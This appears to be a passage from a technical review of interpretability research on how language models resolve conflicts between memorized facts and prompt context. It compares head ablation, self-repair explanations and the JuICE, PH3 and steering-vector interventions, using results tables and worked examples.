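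Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is the release of a dependence that existed before the ablation. There is good evidence that many components respond in a graded way. However, this evidence doesn't distinguish erasure from iterative inference, because a negative slope means only that a head contributes more when the core contributes less. A backup partly suppressed by a "done" signal would also have a negative slope.

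Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out real backups, components that could have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Head 10.6 may be one. Its direct contribution tripled in Gong and colleagues' experiment, but it was one of the two heads that barely responded in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. The experiments aren't equivalent, since Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two and measured a total effect. With a different replacement value, all ten heads met the test.

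### Thirty percent and 4.5 percent

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalization could explain their results and credit it with at most 4.5% of the response. This seems to contradict the 30% estimate, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict the next token in ordinary text | Judge a statement true or false |
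| Component altered | One attention head | One or two MLP neurons |
| Replacement | The head's output on unrelated text | The neurons' activation on the opposite statement, or a more extreme value |
| Effect of normalization measured | Change in the correct token's whole logit | Change in one later neuron's contribution |
| Compared with | The altered head's direct effect | The total change in the later neuron's contribution |
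| Share | About 30% | At most 4.5% |

The fourth row accounts for much of the difference. Suppose that normalization enlarges everything by 3%. A logit of 10 gains 0.3 points, which is large compared with a head's contribution of 1 point. A single neuron's contribution of −1 changes only to −1.03. If that contribution in fact moves from −1 to +0.5, normalization has pushed it slightly in the wrong direction, and multiplying by a positive factor could not have reversed its sign. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization pushed in the wrong direction in half the cases they checked.

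The replacements also affect the residual stream differently. Substituting output from unrelated text tends to shorten the stream, because the removed vector had pointed in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Substituting an activation from the opposite statement adds a different vector in place of the removed one. In Gemma and Qwen, the stream on true statements grew longer as the dose became more extreme.

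The audit was also small, covering one later neuron in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. The 4.5% comes from a dose far outside the natural range. When the core had exactly the partner's activation, the largest share was 0.6%.

The two figures are therefore compatible, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that normalization matters in deletion experiments but hardly at all in their own. This weakens their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Nearly all the experiments that found self-repair did so by deleting or replacing components, so normalization must account for some of the effect they measured.

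### Halving a head and zeroing it

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers scale a head down instead of removing it. Suppose that a head adds 2 points to London's logit and that the rest of the model restores 1.4 of them when the head is gone:

| Invented response | Points lost when the head is halved | Points lost when the head is zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 1.0 | 2.0 |
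| Compensation in proportion to the loss | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A backup that stays off until the head's signal is gone | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With the backup in the last row, halving the head's output does more harm than removing the head. Iterative inference predicts this if any remaining trace of the "done" signal stops the later heads from compensating. If the later heads respond to the signal's strength, the second row applies.

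Erasure in proportion to the head's output also belongs in the second row. Normalization nearly fits there too, because halving the head's output shrinks the stream by roughly half as much as removing it. Copy suppression should change gradually but not linearly, because the suppressing head's attention passes through a softmax. If other heads still predict London strongly, halving one head's output may barely reduce the suppression.

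The available evidence favors graded compensation, in which other components respond even to partial damage, though none of it comes from heads that compete over a context answer and a memorized one. Gupta and colleagues damaged ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M by storing their weights at very low precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 points. The output fell by only 0.54 points, so the model offset about two thirds of the loss.

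Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from damaged prompts rather than from a missing head, but they tested partial changes in a similar way. They moved a model's internal state on a clean prompt part of the way towards its state on a damaged one. A straight-line estimate closely predicted the change in the logit when they moved the state a quarter of the way. When they moved it the whole way, the estimate's error was about eight times larger on prompts where the model failed than on prompts where it recovered. Small changes may therefore show a component's ordinary influence more reliably than complete ones.

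Under the dose law, the result of halving or zeroing depends on the component's normal range. The invented neuron above has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and the same two operations give it these doses:

| Statement | Normal | Halved | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (activation 6) | +1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| False (activation 2) | +1 | +1.5 | +2 |

On the true statement, zeroing pushes the neuron's activation past its value for a false statement rather than removing its information. At that level, the linear relationship no longer holds. On the false statement, both operations strengthen the usual signal. Averaging over the two statements would therefore combine opposite interventions.

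Zeroing a head can create effects that no real prompt produces. The head's output may never be zero on real text, or may never be zero in combination with the rest of the stream. The later layers were not trained on such combinations, so they may not respond sensibly. Rushing and Nanda found a clear example in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where only normalization can respond. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even where the head had been contributing positively to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

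Other replacements reduce the problem but don't remove it. A mean over equal numbers of true and false statements is neutral on average, but in Ahmad and colleagues' data it gave doses as extreme as 5.1 on single pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put name mover 9.6 outside its natural range on 40% of pairs and name mover 9.9 on 8%. Resample ablation changes almost nothing when the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, but reverses the signal when it comes from one of the opposite kind.

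A knowledge conflict would complicate the scale further, because there is more than one contrast to measure. If a head reads both "London" and "Poland", the dose would have to be measured separately for each. Zeroing the head changes both at once, by different amounts, so the response of later components would not show which source they had depended on.

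## What interventions on heads can rely on

If removing any one of ten heads helps a model ignore a false passage, removing all ten might seem likely to help even more. Li and colleagues tested this in Gemma under coherent conflicts. Using a small part of their data on capitals, they ranked heads by how much zeroing each one raised the probability of the correct capital. On the remaining prompts, they zeroed the highest-ranked heads together:

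| Heads removed together | Probability of the correct capital |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

The first three removals raised the probability by 0.21, not far below the 0.27 that three separate gains of 0.09 would give. The next seven lowered it by 0.10, although each of those removals had raised it when made alone.

Li and colleagues draw their explanation from their two-layer transformer, where removing an early head can make a later head support the correct capital, so that removing the later head as well is a mistake. Two other explanations are possible. Later components may have compensated for the missing heads, although this is an inference from other tasks because the experiment did not measure self-repair. Zeroing ten heads may also have damaged the model. The probability of the false capital would help separate these explanations.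 If it rose between the third and tenth removals, the model had moved back toward the answer given in the context, whereas a fall in the probabilities of both capitals would suggest damage.

### JuICE: consistent heads and two runs

Li and colleagues designed an intervention called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") for heads that reverse between conflict types and for heads that change when others are altered. To make a model answer from memory, it works like this:

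1. Take four examples that cover prompts with no conflict, substitution conflicts and coherent conflicts.
2. Scale one head's output at a time, up and down by several factors, and record how the probability of the correct answer changes. Add up the changes separately for each type of prompt.
3. Drop every head whose total is negative for any type. This leaves one list of heads that help when strengthened and another of heads that help when weakened or reversed. Keep the top five on each list, or the top ten in larger models.
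4. Run the model normally on a new prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
5. Run the model on the same prompt again. Add a positive multiple of the saved output to each head on the first list and a negative multiple to each head on the second.

The two multiples are chosen on validation data, so the method needs more labeled examples than the four used to select the heads. Step 3 should exclude heads that reverse between conflict types, such as head 9.3 in Gemma.

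The second run matters only for heads that come after another altered head. Let $h$ be a head's saved output, $h'$ its output in the altered run, and $\beta$ the multiple. JuICE and its single-run version, which Li and colleagues call JuNE ("Just Run Once"), replace the head's output with

$$\text{JuICE: } h'+\beta h,\qquad\qquad \text{JuNE: } (1+\beta)\,h'.$$

If nothing earlier has changed, $h'$ equals $h$ and the two formulas give the same result. With $\beta=-1$, JuNE sets each chosen head's output to zero, while JuICE sets it to $h'-h$, the change in that output.

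The two-layer transformer shows why this can help. In the invented case with $C_1=2.5$, the second head favors London until the first head is removed, and then it favors Warsaw. Applying $\beta=-1$ to both heads gives these logits:

| Intervention | London | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Remove the first head only | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| JuNE on both heads | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE on both heads | −0.42 | 0.30 |

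JuNE deletes the second head's output just when it has become useful. JuICE subtracts what the head wrote in the normal run. That output mostly supported London, so subtracting it makes Warsaw the top answer.

The same arithmetic could put JuICE at a disadvantage if a later head is a backup for the context answer. Suppose this head normally adds 0.2 points to London's logit but adds 1.0 once an earlier head is removed. JuNE with $\beta=-1$ removes the whole 1.0, while JuICE subtracts only the saved 0.2 and leaves 0.8. This is an inference from the formulas, and no published experiment appears to have checked whether the heads that JuICE selects include backups. JuICE probably doesn't select many of them, because a search that scales one head at a time tends to miss backups.

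### The comparison with PH3

Li and colleagues tested these methods on six kinds of fact in six models, but selected heads using capitals only. They gave PH3, the pruning method from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, either the 200 examples of its original design or the same four as JuICE. The table gives the average share of correct, memorized answers in Gemma:

| Method | No conflict | Substitution conflict | Coherent conflict |
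|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| PH3, 4 examples | 63.5% | 25.7% | 0.1% |
| PH3, 200 examples | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuNE (one run) | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE (two runs) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

PH3 also lowered accuracy on prompts without a false statement, where there was no conflict to resolve. With 200 examples, it reduced Gemma's accuracy on book authors from 73.0% to 33.3%.

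Gemma is one of the models on which PH3 did worst. Under substitution conflicts, PH3 with 200 examples almost matched JuICE in Llama 2 (82.0% against 82.5%) and slightly beat it in Olmo (78.4% against 77.5%). Under coherent conflicts, JuICE did better in all six models, with leads ranging from 4 points in Olmo to 50 points in Phi-2, where PH3 had no effect.

The second run accounts for only part of this advantage. Across the six models, JuICE beat JuNE by 4 to 16 points under substitution and by 3 to 21 under coherent conflicts. In Gemma, JuNE had already raised accuracy under coherent conflicts from almost zero to 52.7%. Unlike PH3, JuNE can strengthen or reverse heads as well as remove them, and it selects them on several types of prompt. Because these differences occur together, comparing the two methods doesn't show how much the consistency requirement contributes.

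The averages also hide where PH3 fails. These are its results in Llama 3 8B with 200 examples:

| Kind of fact | Substitution conflict | Coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Official languages | 96.3% | 84.0% |
| Athletes' sports | 86.5% | 14.1% |
| Book authors | 87.4% | 4.9% |
| Company headquarters | 55.3% | 9.4% |

Heads selected on capitals still worked when the conflict became coherent, and most also worked on other subjects as long as the false statement was a single sentence. When both the subject and the type of conflict changed, they still worked on official languages, which are closely related to capitals, but largely failed on sports, book authors and company headquarters. Testing only one of these changes at a time would have overstated how reliable the heads were.

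JuICE can also make models follow the prompt. Li and colleagues selected heads using prompts that ask for a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, then tested them on those prompts and four other tasks. In Gemma, the average share of answers that followed the prompt was 45.0% without intervention, 60.0% with PH3 and 66.2% with JuICE. Much of JuICE's lead over PH3 came from proverb endings, and without that task it shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.5. In StableLM, JuICE was ahead on average only because of proverb endings. On the other four tasks, PH3 averaged 50.0% and JuICE 46.4%, mainly because PH3 was much better at translating altered proverbs (72.1% against 53.1%).

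Context-aware decoding, which does not modify heads, sometimes works better than JuICE or PH3. It compares a model's predictions with and without the passage and amplifies the difference. On NQ-Swap, where the passages have been altered, StableLM gave the passage's answer 37.0% of the time with context-aware decoding, compared with 13.0% with JuICE and 11.5% with PH3. Context-aware decoding also came first on this task in Olmo and Phi-2.

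### Working interventions and correct labels

An intervention can succeed even if the label behind it is wrong. Reversing the geographic head that Yu and colleagues found made Pythia-1.4b follow false statements about capitals, although the head was not a general store of memorized facts. PH3 scores heads that suppress the context answer higher than heads that supply the memorized one, but removing the heads it selects still shifts answers towards the prompt. A developer who cares only about those prompts doesn't need to know why the intervention works.

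JuICE's success is some evidence that heads have stable roles. In Llama 3, intervening on heads selected using prompts about capitals raised accuracy on prompts about company founders under coherent conflicts from zero to 55.6%, close to the 61.1% that the unaltered model achieved without a conflict. This would be unlikely if the effect of every influential head changed direction with each new subject or passage. At least some sets of heads have a net effect that carries over between different kinds of prompts.

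JuICE measures only whether scaling a head makes the desired answer more likely. A head that promotes both answers can pass this test, so passing doesn't show that a head serves only one source. For example, if other words have most of the probability, strengthening the invented head C makes both cities more likely, so JuICE could select it to promote either answer.

A correct description of a head doesn't guarantee a good intervention. Researchers understand the copy-suppression head 10.7 in GPT-2 small unusually well, but strengthening it together with head 11.10 helps only when the prompt contains a falsehood. A developer using this to resist planted falsehoods would need to know in advance which prompts contain them.

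Self-repair could also offset the removal of a correctly labeled context head, in which case strengthening the head might work better than removing it. This too is an inference, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) provides related evidence on choosing heads when instructions conflict. Selecting heads by their direct effects worked about as well as selecting them by a gradient that also accounts for later components. Steering a random half of all heads worked much worse and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Direct effects may therefore be good enough for choosing which heads to steer, but neither measure would reveal a backup that becomes active only after a head is removed.

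### Choosing heads for each prompt

If heads change roles with the input, a method could choose them separately for each prompt. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) did this with JuICE in *Where Knowledge Collides*, for a different kind of conflict, between two facts a model had learned in training. They trained four models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as their university. For each example, they selected the heads that contributed most to the answer they wanted.

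This worked well for invented people but less well for real people and events. Pham and colleagues found far more heads specialized in one of the two competing facts when the people were invented, which may explain the gap. They found no evidence of universal heads that resolve such conflicts. Interventions on whole layers showed a similar gap. When they replaced the output of attention layer 44 in GPT-2 XL with that of a model trained without the contradictions, the answer changed in 21% of the invented cases and 9% of the real ones.

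Selecting heads by their contribution to a particular answer requires knowing that answer beforehand. This is fine for studying a model, but in an application the two competing answers are usually unknown.

Lin and colleagues avoided this requirement by training a small network to predict, from the model's internal state, which heads would retrieve information at the next token. They tested the predictions on questions that require combining facts from several passages. At each retrieval step, the model could see only the parts of the text to which five chosen heads attended most. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers:

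| Model | Heads chosen at each step | Fixed heads | Fixed random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% | 39.8% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.4% | 42.8% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 27.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.4% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2% | 18.6% | 8.6% |

Only Llama 3.1 8B gained much from choosing heads at each step, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better. Lin and colleagues suggest that each head in this smaller model may have to serve several functions, but they did not test this. The experiment used heads to find relevant text and left their outputs unchanged, so it doesn't show that scaling the outputs of heads chosen at each step would resolve a knowledge conflict.

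Another option is to intervene on the same heads but vary the change made to them. *IDEEA* (2026), a steering method, groups a head's past outputs into clusters, each with its own steering direction. For a new prompt, it can use either the nearest cluster's direction or the direction most closely aligned with the head's current output. This allows for a head that does different things on different prompts, but the method is not specific to knowledge conflicts.

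None of these experiments tests selecting heads for each prompt when the prompt conflicts with a memorized fact. They also don't solve the problem that heads suited to a prompt individually can still interfere with each other when altered together.

### Steering a direction in the residual stream

Some recent methods don't select heads at all, and instead add a vector to the residual stream. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, computed such a vector by running each question with and without a false passage. At the last position, they averaged the residual stream separately over the two sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

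$$v=\bar x_{\text{question only}}-\bar x_{\text{false passage and question}},\qquad x'=x+\alpha v.$$

Here $x$ is the stream on a new prompt and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. A positive $\alpha$ should favor the memorized answer and a negative one the context answer. The intervention applies to a single layer, chosen from all but the final one, where the two averages differ most in direction.

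On NQ-Swap, this raised the share of memorized answers in four models from between 33% and 47% to between 55% and 81%. It beat JuICE by 1 to 3 points and PH3 by 7 to 19. Towards the context answer, it beat JuICE in three of the four models. (The results table credits each of the two older methods to the other's authors, which leaves some doubt about which row belongs to which method.)

The gap was clearer on harder tasks, such as answering from retrieved documents, remembering earlier conversations and following detailed instructions. Lou and colleagues ran seven such tests on each of the four models. Their direction improved all 28 results, while JuICE lowered 23, left two unchanged and raised three. Most of the direction's gains were a few points, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on following deliberately false documents from 62% to 82%.

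As in the comparison between JuICE and PH3, the testers had designed the winning method themselves. Many of the harder tasks also don't involve a conflict with a memorized fact. For example, a model may fail to use part of a long conversation even when it has no stored answer that competes with it.

Using a direction avoids some of the problems of altering heads. It makes a single change at a single point, so there aren't multiple interventions that could counteract one another. It also carries over between conflict types better than the individual heads that reversed. Lou and colleagues computed a direction from substitution conflicts, and it also shifted answers under coherent conflicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction computed on NQ-Swap raised the rate of memorized answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on coherent passages from Li and colleagues' dataset.

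The same direction hardly worked on CounterFact, where memorized answers rose only from 35.7% to 38.9% and context answers from 60.0% to 60.7%. On the coherent passages, its effect also varied between models, and in Qwen3-8B it raised memorized answers only from 2.4% to 27.4%. Steering had no effect on some prompts. For example, after a false statement that George V Coast is in Africa, even strong steering did not recover the right answer, Antarctica.

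Steering towards either source also reduced accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions that the models had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to between 81% and 98% with the memory direction, and to between 86% and 92% with the context direction. An application that left the intervention on would get some such questions wrong.

Strength is another weakness. Lou and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in Llama 3.1 8B on MacNoise, a set of questions with altered retrieved passages:

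| Strength | Valid outputs | Share with the memorized answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,047 | 46.7% |
| 1.6 (chosen) | 749 | 72.4% |
| 1.8 | 689 | 70.4% |
| 2.0 | 159 | 62.3% |

The percentages must refer only to valid outputs, since 62.3% of 1,047 is far more than 159. If the missing outputs count as failures, memorized answers at the chosen strength rose only from about 490 to 540. By the same count, steering towards the context raised context answers from about 290 to 310. Much of the apparent success on this dataset could therefore come from excluding failed outputs.

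It is also unclear what the direction represents. Lou and colleagues computed two more directions by replacing the false passage with a true or an irrelevant one. All three directions were similar (cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90). On the coherent passages, the direction from false passages raised memorized answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, the one from true passages to 72.6%, and the one from irrelevant passages to 74.0%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, and may come from a difference between prompts with and without a passage. The label "knowledge-selection direction" is open to question in the same way as "memory head".

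The effect of adding a vector also depends on how later components respond. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) used separate vectors to steer between original training, later fine-tuning and the prompt. The experiment excluded the last three layers because a vector added there leaves too few later layers to integrate it and severely disrupts the output. Later heads could in principle offset part of such a vector, as they do after an ablation, but this is an inference that these experiments did not test.

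Other studies have steered between memory and context with different vectors. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) trained a classifier on the residual stream to find a direction for conflicts in code generation. *REAL* (2025) used classifiers to choose layers for an existing method that builds vectors from sparse autoencoder features. In Llama 3 8B, it found useful layers outside the original method's range of 13 to 16. The success of an intervention at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model's choice can be changed only there.

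### How far a successful intervention generalizes

Removing selected heads should have a larger effect than removing random ones, but this check alone doesn't identify what the selected heads do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five heads for their effect on a copying task. On new examples, removing them had an average effect of 0.412 on the study's measure of performance, compared with 0.029 for random sets. But removing them also affected arithmetic, and the difference between the two effects, 0.139, was within the range for random heads. The experiment showed that the five heads mattered for copying, but not that they were specific to it. An intervention on context heads needs a similar comparison with tasks that involve no conflict.

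Interventions on heads also need to be tested on new wordings. Li and colleagues reran JuICE with fairly mild rephrasings of the prompts, some of which began with phrases such as "In case you didn't know". Average accuracy on conflicts fell by 3 to 14 points across three models, but remained far above that of the unaltered models. Llama 3's accuracy on company headquarters fell from 75.9% to 47.7% under substitution conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues tested a much wider range of prompts. They conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model, and warn against generalizing from one template and dataset.

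The prompts in most of these experiments are also simpler than those in real applications. Li and colleagues note that real passages are often only partly irrelevant, and that the passage and the model's memory may not give clearly distinct answers. A passage might correctly report a country's new president but give an outdated population. Steering the model towards memory or context for the whole prompt would then get one answer right and the other wrong.

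A successful intervention supports a claim only about the model, type of prompt, strength and set of heads tested. In one test, Gemma was given questions after a short passage that supported a false answer. Adding scaled copies of the saved outputs of up to ten heads, with multiples tuned on validation data, made the model give the memorized answer to most of the questions. Changing the multiples, using only half of the heads or applying the same settings to long retrieved documents would each need a new test.
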